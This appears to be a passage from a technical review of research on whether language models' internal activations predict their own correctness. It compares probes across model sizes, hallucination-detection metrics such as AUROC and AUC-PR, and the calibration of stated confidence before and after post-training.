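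| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.826 | 0.708 | 0.880 | 0.770 | 0.835 | 0.499 |

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the signal is strongest and most consistent in the 70B model. The table only partly supports this. On medals, the AUROC rises from 0.680 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.770 in Llama 3.3 70B, a difference much larger than the variation between test folds. On people, the AUROC falls slightly, from 0.722 to 0.708, and four of the five smaller models do better than the 70B model. On cities, Mistral 7B equals the 70B model with a tenth of the parameters.

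The ranking also depends on which layer is used. The table uses each model's best layer on TriviaQA. For the 70B model this was layer 76 of 80, much closer to the output than in the other models. If each model uses its best layer for each test, the 70B model moves from fifth to first on arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.979, but Mistral 7B overtakes it on cities, with 0.914 against 0.890.

The best evidence for an effect of size comes from comparing the probe with a baseline that uses only the question's text. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained a classifier on text embeddings (vectors from a separate model that represent a text's meaning) to predict each model's success. Averaged over people, cities and medals, the probe's AUROC exceeded the classifier's by 0.18 in the 70B model, 0.12 in the 32B model and 0.06 to 0.09 in the four smaller ones. The internal states of the two largest models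 therefore seem to add more information beyond the question's wording. Part of the 70B model's margin arises because the baseline does worst on that model.

Accuracy may explain why the results for people and medals differ. The 70B model gave the right birth year for 97.6% of people, compared with 67.4% for Llama 3.1 8B. The 70B model is therefore close to recognising everyone, at which point familiarity no longer helps to predict errors. On medals, the 70B model answered 83.5% correctly and the 8B model 46.0%, so there were still many errors to predict. The two Llama models differ in more than size, since the larger one comes from a later release and has had instruction training.

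The 70B model's stated confidence was also informative in one case, arithmetic. When asked how likely it was to answer each question correctly, the model gave percentages that predicted its success with an AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.835 for the probe at the standard layer.

### Larger models need fewer examples

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained the probe on smaller samples of TriviaQA. It worked well with 160 questions, and with 2,560 it matched its performance on the full set of about 48,500. The probe needed fewer questions to reach its best performance on the larger models. The researchers suggest that correctness becomes more distinct in a model's state as size increases.

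Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured a similar effect more precisely, but for a different signal. Their probes judged whether supplied statements such as "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" were true. They used seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and between 32 and one million labelled statements. They defined a probe's error $E$ as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing gives 0.5. For a model with $N$ billion parameters and a probe trained on $D$ labels, they found that approximately

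$$E(N, D) = E(N) + \bigl(0.5 - E(N)\bigr)\,\frac{D_0}{D_0 + D}, \qquad E(N) = 0.15\,N^{-0.22}$$

$E(N)$ is the lowest error a probe on that model can reach, and $D_0$ is the number of labels the probe needs to get halfway from guessing to that error. $D_0$ was 8,200 for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. It is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of model size, so a probe on a model four times as large needs about half as many labels. With a million labels, the probe's error fell from 0.18 on the smallest model to 0.056 on the largest.

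This improvement is less surprising than an improvement in advance prediction would be, because Wu and Wei gave every model the same statements, and a model that has learned more facts can identify more of the false ones. In advance prediction, the labels depend on the model's own answers, so learning more facts does not necessarily make the remaining errors easier to predict.

### Seven models up to 7 billion parameters

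In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to much smaller models. They asked seven models 500 TriviaQA questions and trained a logistic regression on the residual stream, read before the first answer token and at the next four positions. Their baseline was output confidence, the probability the model gave to its own answer, adjusted for length.

| | Answers correct | Probe before the answer | Best probe at any position | Output confidence |
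|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M) | 13.2% | 0.619 | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia 160M | 9.6% | 0.481 | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia 410M | 21.0% | 0.631 | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.3% | 0.663 | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.658 | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 43.8% | 0.603 | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.1% | 0.630 | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Roy and colleagues consider the signal in the three smallest models too weak to rely on. In Pythia 160M, the probe applied before the answer did no better than guessing. Above one billion parameters, AUROC does not rise steadily, and the two largest models score lower than the two with about 1.5 billion. These declines may be due to chance, because each AUROC is based on 500 questions and has a standard error of roughly 0.03 to 0.04. The pattern resembles the plateau that Tamoyan and colleagues found in Pythia above 1.4 billion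 parameters.

The scores would probably be higher with a larger training set. Each probe here was trained on about 400 questions, and the one for the Qwen model scored 0.630 on TriviaQA. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used tens of thousands of questions and reached 0.758 with the same model. They also used difference-of-means probes, which may need fewer examples than the logistic regression used here.

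In models with at least 410 million parameters, output confidence predicts whether an answer is right better than the best probe does, with an AUROC 0.101 higher in Pythia 6.9B and 0.081 higher in Qwen2.5 7B. Within the Pythia family, the AUROC of output confidence rises with each increase in model size. But output confidence is available only after the model has written its answer, so it cannot replace a signal that is available before the first token.

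### Predicting success in mathematics

Trivia-trained probes largely fail on GSM8K. Their AUROCs range from 0.499 for the 70B model to 0.601, and training on more trivia questions did not help. A model may have no advance signal of whether it will solve such problems, or the signal may lie along a different direction from the one for trivia.

The second explanation fits the results of *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026), which trained linear probes on mathematics itself. The probes used activations from the tokens between the problem and the answer. They predicted either whether the model's most likely answer was right or whether the most common of five sampled answers was. The table compares two Qwen2.5-Math models. MATH and AIME are sets of competition problems.

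| Test | Problems in the test | Single answer, 1.5B | Single answer, 7B | Most common of five, 1.5B | Most common of five, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.837 | 0.827 | 0.838 | 0.845 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.762 | 0.778 | 0.717 | 0.784 |
| AIME | 30 | 0.911 | 0.753 | 0.712 | 0.765 |

For single answers, the average AUROC over the three tests falls from 0.84 in the smaller model to 0.79 in the larger, but the whole drop comes from AIME, where each AUROC is based on only 30 problems. On the two larger tests, the models are almost equal. The largest gain there, from 0.717 to 0.784 on GSM8K, is also uncertain because the 7B model got only about 70 problems wrong.

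Lugoloobi and colleagues also predicted how often each model would solve a given problem from the American Mathematics Competitions over repeated attempts. The rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates was 0.64 for both models.

Post-training made a bigger difference than size. For four versions of Qwen2.5 7B, the AUROC on MATH was 0.769 for the base model, 0.838 for the general chat model, 0.846 for the mathematics model and 0.739 for a model trained to reason at length. This range of about 0.11 is roughly ten times the difference between the 1.5B and 7B mathematics models on the same test.

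Longer reasoning can also weaken the signal, even when model size stays the same. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort. From the lowest level to the highest, its accuracy on 2,975 American Mathematics Competitions problems rose from 60.3% to 83.7%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.691. On MATH, however, the AUROC stayed at about 0.85. When a model writes thousands of tokens before answering, its success may depend more on steps it has not yet taken when the probe reads its state.

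Another result suggests that prediction improves with model size. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) studies models that can ask a stronger "teacher" model a question while solving mathematics problems. A probe compares the model's state before and after it writes the question, and the probe's predicted success rates were closer to the actual rates in larger models. The probe draws on text the model has already written, so it measures something slightly different from the state at the end of the problem.

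### Above 32 billion parameters

Of the unmodified models tested with a probe that reads only the question, only Llama 3.3 70B has more than 32 billion parameters. Kadavath and colleagues included a 52B model in a regular series of sizes, but they fine-tuned it before collecting its predictions. Roy and colleagues warn against generalising from one large model to another, because the two models of about 7 billion parameters in their study behaved differently from each other.

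Comparing the small models with one another helps show whether the 70B model's advantage comes from its size. On questions about cities, the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have AUROCs from 0.732 to 0.880, a range as wide as the gap between the two Llama models, so the 70B model's advantage could easily come from something other than size. On questions about medals, the same four models range from 0.586 to 0.680, well below the 70B model's 0.770. This is the strongest single result in favour of a larger model, but it comes from one type of question.

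*One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) provides a partial check in a single model family, Qwen2.5. It tests how well the models' own signals predict whether their answers to multiple-choice questions are right. These signals include stated confidence, output probabilities and hidden activations, so some depend on the answer itself. The AUROC rose from near 0.5 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.78 at 7 billion, then was 0.73 to 0.77 at 14 billion, 0.76 to 0.83 at 32 billion and 0.81 at 72 billion. On TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions, the 72B model reached only 0.67.

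Hu interprets these results as a plateau. Using 200 questions for each result is probably enough to detect a large improvement above 7 billion parameters, but might not be enough to detect a modest one. The evidence so far fits a signal that is weak in very small models, becomes usable between 1 and 7 billion parameters, and improves little or unevenly after that. Steady improvement beyond 32 billion parameters is possible, but one model's result on Olympic medals is not enough to establish it.

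## Are the hallucinations of larger models harder to detect?

The best-known evidence that larger models' hallucinations are harder to detect uses a measure that automatically falls as hallucinations become rarer. Studies that use AUROC, which does not fall in this way, mostly find that a probe on a model's own activations works about as well in a large model as in a small one, or slightly better. Detection gets somewhat worse when a small model processes text that a larger one wrote. A detector that examines finished text has more information than one that must predict in advance whether an answer will be right.

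### Writers and readers

Detection involves a writer, the model that produced the text, and a reader, the model that processes the text and whose activations the detector uses. The same model can be both. A larger writer may make subtler mistakes, but a larger reader has learned more facts that can expose them.

If a probe runs on the model that is writing, that model is both the reader and the writer, so the two sizes increase together and their effects may cancel out. Comparing readers of different sizes on the same text isolates the effect of the reader's size. Lee and colleagues did this with 25 models, and AUROC generally rose with the reader's size. Few researchers have kept the reader fixed and varied the writer.

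### Models trained on nothing but facts

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, ran the most controlled experiment. This Google DeepMind team trained models from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of triplets that each have a subject, a predicate and an object, such as an album, "has track" and a song title. With ordinary training text, researchers rarely know whether a model saw a given fact or saw it stated wrongly. The five models had 3.15 million to 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the table of token vectors. They were trained on 1%, 10% or all of the data, or about 7 million, 65 million or 560 million triplets.

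To test a model, Hron and colleagues gave it a subject and a predicate and let it supply the object. They counted the answer as a hallucination if it matched none of the objects recorded for that pair.

For a fixed set of facts, larger models and longer training led to fewer hallucinations. Each fact appears only once per epoch (one pass through the data), and many facts can't be inferred from others, so the models needed 20 or more epochs to approach their lowest hallucination rate. The largest model, trained for longest on the smallest dataset, still hallucinated about 5% of the time on facts it had seen in training. Making it always pick the most likely token lowered this to about 1.5%, but the model then gave fewer of the correct answers when there were several, as when a paper has more than one author.

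Models of the same size, trained for the same number of epochs, hallucinated more when the dataset was larger, because they had more facts to memorise. On facts left out of training, every model hallucinated at least half the time, and very long training tended to raise that rate. Reducing the hallucination rate on the training facts to 5% required a model about ten times as large as the usual rule for balancing model size and data recommends.

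Hron and colleagues then built a separate detector for each model. They sampled five objects for every subject and predicate, trained the detector on 90% of the results and tested it on 5%. A "head" detector adds a new output layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A "full" detector starts from a copy of the model and adjusts all its weights. Both types are as large as the model they judge, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of detector size from the effect of model size. The detectors judged either the whole triplet or its individual tokens. In early trials, predicting a hallucination before the model generated the object was less accurate than judging it afterwards.

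Full detectors did better than head detectors, and accuracy tended to rise with model size. Hron and colleagues point out that accuracy is misleading here, since a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate if only 5% of outputs are hallucinated. They therefore used the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR), which averages precision over all levels of recall. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged outputs that are hallucinated. AUC-PR was lowest for the largest models, so they concluded that the more powerful a model is, the harder its hallucinations are to detect.

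### Precision depends on how common hallucinations are

Hron and colleagues state that AUC-PR does not depend on the share of outputs that are hallucinated. This is a mistake, because precision does depend on it:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

Here $\pi$ is the share of outputs that are hallucinated, $r$ is recall, and $f$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the detector flags.

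A detector's precision can fall when a larger model hallucinates less often, even if the detector tells hallucinated outputs from correct ones equally well. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of correct outputs. If a small model hallucinates in 500 of 1,000 outputs, the detector raises 400 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so its precision is 0.89. If a larger model hallucinates in only 50 of 1,000, the detector raises 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones, and its precision falls to 0.30.

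The same thing happens to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUC-PR). The table shows the AUC-PR of a detector whose AUROC is always 0.921, assuming its scores follow normal distributions with equal spread ($d' = 2$).

| Share of outputs hallucinated | Precision at 80% recall and 10% false alarms | AUC-PR when AUROC is 0.921 | AUC-PR of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
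| 20% | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

A detector would need an AUROC of about 0.99 to reach an AUC-PR of 0.92 when only 5% of outputs are hallucinated. A larger model's detector could therefore have a much higher AUROC and still have a lower AUC-PR.

### How much of the trend this could explain

The effect is large enough to give the largest models the lowest AUC-PR even if all the detectors were equally good. In Hron and colleagues' results, AUC-PR falls together with the hallucination rate, which is consistent with this explanation. They acknowledge as a limitation that the imbalance between hallucinated and correct outputs strongly affected the detectors and that they did not adjust for it. They report no AUROC, so the experiment does not show whether detectability falls, stays the same or rises with model size.

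The simplest way to settle the question would be to report AUROC, or to compute AUC-PR on equal numbers of hallucinated and correct outputs. The existing curves may even be enough, because each point on them can be converted into a false-alarm rate if the hallucination rate is known:

$$f = r \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

For example, suppose one model hallucinates 5% of the time and another hallucinates half the time. At 80% recall, the first model's detector has a precision of 0.5 and the second's has a precision of 0.89. The first detector's precision-recall curve looks much worse, but its false-alarm rate is only 4.2%, compared with 10% for the second.

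Some differences would remain even in a balanced test. A detector for a model that rarely hallucinates has fewer hallucinations to learn from, which could make the detector itself worse. The larger model has also memorised the easier facts, so its remaining mistakes may concern facts that are hard for any detector. An ideal comparison would balance the detectors' training data as well and test the models on the same facts.

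The fall in precision matters to anyone using the detector, whatever its cause. In the example, 70% of the alarms are false at a 5% hallucination rate. However, the detector misses 10 hallucinations per 1,000 outputs, compared with 100 for the smaller model.

No direct replication appears to have been published. *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) later tested a detector on Phi-3 models with 3.8, 7 and 13 billion parameters. The detector looks for inconsistencies about key facts. Its AUC-PR was similar at all three sizes, with moderate gains for the larger models on two of three datasets. Here too, the scores have to be judged against the hallucination rate. For the smallest model on one set of questions, AUC-PR was 0.69, but 65% of the answers were hallucinated, so guessing would score 0.65.

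### Three sizes of Qwen2.5

AUROC does not change with the hallucination rate, provided the labels are correct and the outputs are otherwise alike. *ICR Probe* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare detectors on three Qwen2.5 models, each processing its own answers. For each layer, the paper's method compares the tokens that the layer attends to with the tokens whose vectors its update to the residual stream points towards. A large mismatch suggests that the update comes mainly from knowledge stored in the MLP, not from the context. A small neural network then uses the average mismatch in each layer to predict whether the answer is hallucinated.

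| Dataset | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.792 | 0.800 | 0.802 |
| SQuAD | 0.778 | 0.746 | 0.763 |
| HotpotQA | 0.791 | 0.792 | 0.775 |
| TriviaQA | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.785 |

Zhang and colleagues' probe has an average AUROC of 0.78 at every model size, and they conclude that the signal is largely independent of scale. However, the probe receives only one number per layer, so it can't benefit from the wider residual stream of a larger model. Azaria and Mitchell's classifier, SAPLMA, uses the full state, but its average AUROC shows no steady trend either: 0.74 at 3B, 0.77 at 7B and 0.74 at 14B.

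### Entity probes at 8 and 70 billion parameters

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to a 70B model and to texts of several paragraphs. They asked models for detailed answers on subjects such as biology, famous people and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then marked the names, dates, citations and similar items in each answer and checked them with web search. An item counted as hallucinated if the search results contradicted it or could not confirm it.

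A linear probe, trained on activations from about 95% of the way through the network, scores every token as the model writes. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The table compares the probe's AUROCs with those of two measures of output uncertainty for Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, each on text it generated. LongFact and LongFact++ cover long answers on general topics, and HealthBench covers medical ones.

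| Texts | Linear probe, 8B | Linear probe, 70B | Token entropy, 8B | Token entropy, 70B | Semantic entropy, 8B | Semantic entropy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 0.854 | 0.867 | 0.742 | 0.712 | 0.719 | 0.714 |
| LongFact++ | 0.868 | 0.894 | 0.730 | 0.739 | 0.708 | 0.676 |
| HealthBench | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.665 | 0.647 | 0.654 | 0.604 |
| TriviaQA | 0.918 | 0.948 | 0.938 | 0.842 | 0.910 | 0.810 |
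| MATH | 0.845 | 0.864 | 0.782 | 0.689 | 0.852 | 0.793 |

The probe does slightly better on the 70B model in every row. On LongFact, it catches 65% of hallucinated entities at a 10% false-alarm rate, compared with 59% for the 8B model. One would expect the opposite if larger models' hallucinations were harder to detect from their own activations.

The measures of output uncertainty mostly get worse at detecting hallucinations. On TriviaQA, token entropy beats the probe in the 8B model but trails it by 0.106 in the 70B model. One possible reason is that the larger model is more confident when it is wrong, so its mistakes are harder to detect from its output probabilities. Yet Roy and colleagues found that output confidence predicted correctness better in larger Pythia models, up to 6.9 billion parameters. The choice of questions may contribute to the difference. Obeso and colleagues kept only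 trivia questions that a model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five, so the two Llama models had different test questions. The comparison also includes only these two models, which come from different releases.

Obeso and colleagues also tested a stronger detector that adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the layers before the probe. Its AUROC rose from 0.894 at 8B to 0.905 at 70B on LongFact but fell from 0.885 to 0.875 on MATH. Asking a model whether one of its own sentences contained a hallucination worked moderately well for trivia (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) and poorly for long answers (0.58 to 0.68). The 70B model was substantially better at this than the 8B model.

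### Swapping the readers

Probes on a larger model detect hallucinations in the same text slightly better. Obeso and colleagues applied probes on the 8B and 70B Llama models to the same 224 texts, all generated by the 8B model. The AUROC was 0.910 for the probe on the 8B model and 0.933 for the probe on the 70B model. With labels from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, it was 0.923 and 0.941.

They then added Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, and tested every combination of the five models as writer and reader. For each model, they trained a LoRA probe on the model's own text and applied it to text by the others. Moving a probe to another model's text typically changed its AUROC by only 0.02 to 0.04. Within this narrow range, probes on larger readers scored higher on every writer's text, and every reader's probe scored higher on text by smaller writers.

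This is better evidence that the writer's size matters than Hron and colleagues' AUC-PR results are. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a larger model states correct facts that a smaller reader has not learned, so the probe can't recognise them as correct. If so, some of the difficulty comes from false alarms on true statements rather than from especially deceptive errors. This would also explain why the 70B model's own probe does well, since the reader and the writer have then learned the same facts.

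The advantage of probes on larger models has other possible explanations. Obeso and colleagues note that a LoRA probe on a larger model has more trainable parameters. The two Llama models also supplied 8,000 long training texts each, while the other three supplied 2,000 each.

Labelling errors could make larger models' hallucinations look harder to detect. In a test on passages with deliberately inserted mistakes, the labelling system marked 15.8% of the correct entities it examined as hallucinated. Suppose it has the same error rate on real text and catches every true hallucination among the entities it examines. If 40% of those entities are hallucinated, 19% of the "hallucinated" labels are wrong. If a larger model hallucinates only 20% of them, 39% are wrong. A good probe would then get a lower AUROC on the larger model's text because a larger share of the entities labelled as hallucinated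 are correct. Human-checked labels for a sample of each model's text would show how large this effect is.

### Small readers for text with a source

A reader model needs less knowledge if it can compare the text with a source document. *Hallucination Detection via Activations of Open-Weight Proxy Analyzers* (Singh, Paudel and Roy, 2026) tested seven reader models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters in this setting. Its main benchmark, RAGTruth, contains summaries and answers that six other models wrote from documents. The detector uses 18 kinds of signals, including how much each attention head attends to the source.

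The best AUROC for each reader ranged from 0.814 to 0.837, though the largest reader was eighteen times the size of the smallest. The smallest, Qwen2.5 0.5B, reached 0.825. Llama 3B scored slightly higher than Llama 8B (0.824 against 0.819), while the larger Qwen and Gemma readers scored slightly higher than the smaller ones.

Some signals are the same for every reader, which narrows the range of results. These include a separate hallucination detector's score, the answer's length and its word overlap with the source. Singh and colleagues found that attention features accounted for over 88% of the total feature importance in one of their classifiers. But there are hundreds of attention features and only one detector score, so this percentage doesn't show how well each reader would do without the detector. On medical questions, where background knowledge presumably helps more, the range was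 wider, from 0.952 for Pythia 1.4B to 0.990 for Qwen2.5 7B.

Singh and colleagues also list results for each of the six models that wrote the texts, including three sizes of Llama 2. These results can't be used to tell whether text from larger models is harder to check, because the processed dataset did not record which model wrote each text and the groups in the table are synthetic.

### Benchmarks that give away the answer

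High scores from small readers may also reflect an easy benchmark. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 detection methods on six datasets, four of which place both a correct and a hallucinated answer in the prompt. It compared the methods with a simple score that uses no language model and is based only on how similarly the two answers are worded. This score reached an AUROC of 0.98 on the HaluEval dataset.

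Hussain and Kantarcioglu's DRIFT probe uses the differences between a model's states in four upper layers. It scored 0.96 on HaluEval's supplied answers but only 0.62 on answers the model wrote itself. All seven readers in Singh and colleagues' study scored at least 0.997 on HaluEval, so their result provides little evidence about whether a reader's size matters.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu ran the leading probes on 12 models with 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, using two datasets, TruthfulQA and HaluBench. Both datasets have a fixed set of labels, so the comparison appears to vary the model being probed and not the model that wrote the answers. They conclude that size matters on TruthfulQA but not on HaluBench. DRIFT's AUROC on TruthfulQA ranges from 0.590 for Gemma 3 4B to 0.808 for Qwen2.5 72B, while on HaluBench the 72B model and Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, both reach 0.900.

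Comparisons within a model family show a less clear contrast. Each cell in the table gives the smaller model's AUROC, then the larger one's.

| Family | TruthfulQA, SAPLMA | TruthfulQA, DRIFT | HaluBench, SAPLMA | HaluBench, DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4B and 12B | 0.634, 0.655 | 0.590, 0.600 | 0.895, 0.935 | 0.896, 0.913 |
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | 0.656, 0.751 | 0.628, 0.729 | 0.824, 0.911 | 0.839, 0.915 |
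| Qwen3, 8B and 32B | 0.671, 0.706 | 0.675, 0.671 | 0.894, 0.855 | 0.868, 0.880 |

The average gain from the smaller to the larger model is 0.043 on TruthfulQA and 0.032 on HaluBench. Size therefore seems to help on both, mostly in the Llama models, but the differences between model families on HaluBench are large enough to hide this effect. Wording may also help small reader models on HaluBench, since the text-only score reaches 0.77.

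The detection method can matter far more than the reader's size. On RAGTruth, the probes DRIFT and SAPLMA did no better than guessing with a 70B reader (0.47 and 0.46), while Singh and colleagues' detector reached 0.825 with a 0.5B reader. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used only 500 examples to train and test the two probes, whereas Singh and colleagues trained on more than 10,000 from RAGTruth alone. Singh and colleagues' detector also measures attention to the source document directly, which the probes do not.

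### Mistakes that a model repeats

Detectability also depends on the kind of mistake. Many detectors sample several answers and treat disagreement as a warning sign, so they miss errors that a model repeats every time. In *The Detectability Gap*, Darshan, A and colleagues (2026) studied this in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question three times. When all three answers were wrong, they called the error stable if at least two answers agreed and variable otherwise. In one stable error, a model gave baseball as the sport of the footballer Masahito Noto all three times.

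Disagreement between answers separated variable errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96, but the AUROCs for stable errors were only 0.34 to 0.55. Much of this gap arises because the two groups of errors are themselves defined by agreement between answers. When Darshan and colleagues measured how much the wording of the full responses varied, the gap shrank to between 0.13 and 0.29 but remained in every test.

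The share of stable errors ranged from 16% to 77%, depending on the model and dataset. A detector's overall AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds of error, weighted by how common each kind is. A detector with an AUROC of 0.5 on stable errors and 0.9 on variable ones has an overall AUROC of 0.84 when 16% of errors are stable and 0.59 when 77% are. The errors of models of almost the same size can therefore differ more in detectability than those of the 8B and 70B Llama models do.

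If larger models repeat their mistakes more consistently, detectors that look for disagreement between sampled answers will work less well on them, even if probes on their activations do not. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides some evidence for this from long answers by Qwen3 models. Average semantic entropy on false claims fell from 0.28 in the 0.6B model to 0.19 in the 8B model, so the larger model's samples agreed more when it was wrong. Entropy was also about 30% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the first in a series. The share of false claims that followed another fell from 86% in the 0.6B model to 69% in the 8B model, which partly offset the overall decline in entropy. The comparison covers only false claims, however. If entropy on true claims falls just as much in larger models, entropy will separate true claims from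 false ones equally well at every size.

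## Are larger models better calibrated?

Calibration error usually falls as models get larger, but much of the fall happens because larger models are right more often while their stated confidence hardly changes. Confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers is about equally well calibrated in base models of every size. Post-training can affect calibration as much as size does. Calibration trends are weak evidence about internal signals, because a model's activations can separate right answers from wrong ones even if its stated confidence is poorly calibrated.

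### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. About 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

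Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $N$ is the total. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right:

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 0.20 |
| 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0.10 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.14.

A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy has an ECE of zero. For example, a model that always says 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding errors. A model that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one has the opposite problem, because its confidence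 separates right answers from wrong ones but is badly calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), penalises both faults. The table compares three models that each get 60 of 100 questions right.

| | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the example above | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Always says 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
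| Says 99% if right, 98% if wrong | 0.39 | 1 | 0.38 |

Researchers can often repair calibration by rescaling the confidence. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) proves that a strictly increasing rescaling never changes the AUROC, since it keeps the answers in the same order. Shen used 200 labelled questions to fit a curve from stated confidence to accuracy. On school science questions, this cut the ECE of Gemma 3 1B from 0.687 to 0.030, but the AUROC stayed at 0.516. The model was right only 25.5% of the time, so its rescaled confidence was presumably close to 25% for almost every answer.

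### Where the confidence comes from

Researchers measure a model's confidence in at least four ways. On a multiple-choice question, they can read the probability the model gives to each letter. They can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of "True", which Kadavath and colleagues call P(True). They can sample many answers to the same question and calculate the share that agree. If 35 of a model's 50 answers to "What is the capital of Australia?" name Canberra, in any wording, its confidence in Canberra is 70%. Finally, they can ask the model to state its confidence as a number.

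A model's stated confidence and its token probabilities can differ in calibration. In four models, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 for stated confidence and 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. The token probabilities had already been recalibrated, which gave them an advantage in this comparison.

### Early results up to 52 billion parameters

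Kadavath and colleagues provided influential early evidence that larger models are better calibrated. They tested their four models on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, with the options labelled by letter. Calibration improved with size in almost all cases, and a few solved examples in the prompt improved it further. Calibration also improved with size when the models judged proposed answers as true or false, although the 52B model was overconfident at the extremes.

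These results depended on the question format. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made accuracy and calibration much worse, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. To choose it, a model has to judge whether any of the other options is correct, instead of only comparing concrete options with each other.

Models also had more trouble judging their own answers than those written by people. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and stayed close to 50% for typical answers. Adding examples improved calibration but had less effect on AUROC. Showing the model five of its sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and word problems than for short answers.

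Self-evaluation still became more useful with size. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were more accurate than answers overall, and this advantage grew in larger models. Models of every size were better at classifying answers that smaller models had written, much as Obeso and colleagues later found with probes.

### What post-training does

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that post-training made GPT-4's calibration significantly worse on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Before post-training, the model's probabilities for the letters A to D closely matched its accuracy. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the two versions scored equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of professional and academic exams.

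Kadavath and colleagues had seen a similar loss of calibration in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which concentrates probability on the responses that earn the most reward. They largely fixed it by raising the temperature to 2.5, which divides every logit by 2.5 before probabilities are computed. With two options, this turns a probability of 99% into 86%. The order of the options doesn't change, so the fix suggests that training had made the probabilities too extreme without erasing the information in them.

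Temperature scaling cannot calibrate a model that always states more than 50% confidence but is right less than half the time, because it can move stated confidence towards 50% but never past it. Shen found that several small models were close to this case. Gemma 3 1B still had an expected calibration error of 0.262 at the best temperature.

Base models can also help correct a post-trained model's calibration. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) adjusts the post-trained model's confidence to match a base model's. This lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) on medical questions from 25.2% to 5.4% for a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on example answers and then on human preferences. Using Gemma 3 12B as the base model lowered GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2% to 7.0%, so the correction does not require a large base model.

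The chat format may cause part of the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) notes that researchers had tested chat models only in that format, so it is unclear whether the models are miscalibrated outside it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from a user. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

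Post-training had the opposite effect in one large comparison. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. In the Qwen3 family, post-trained models had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than base models at every size from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters.

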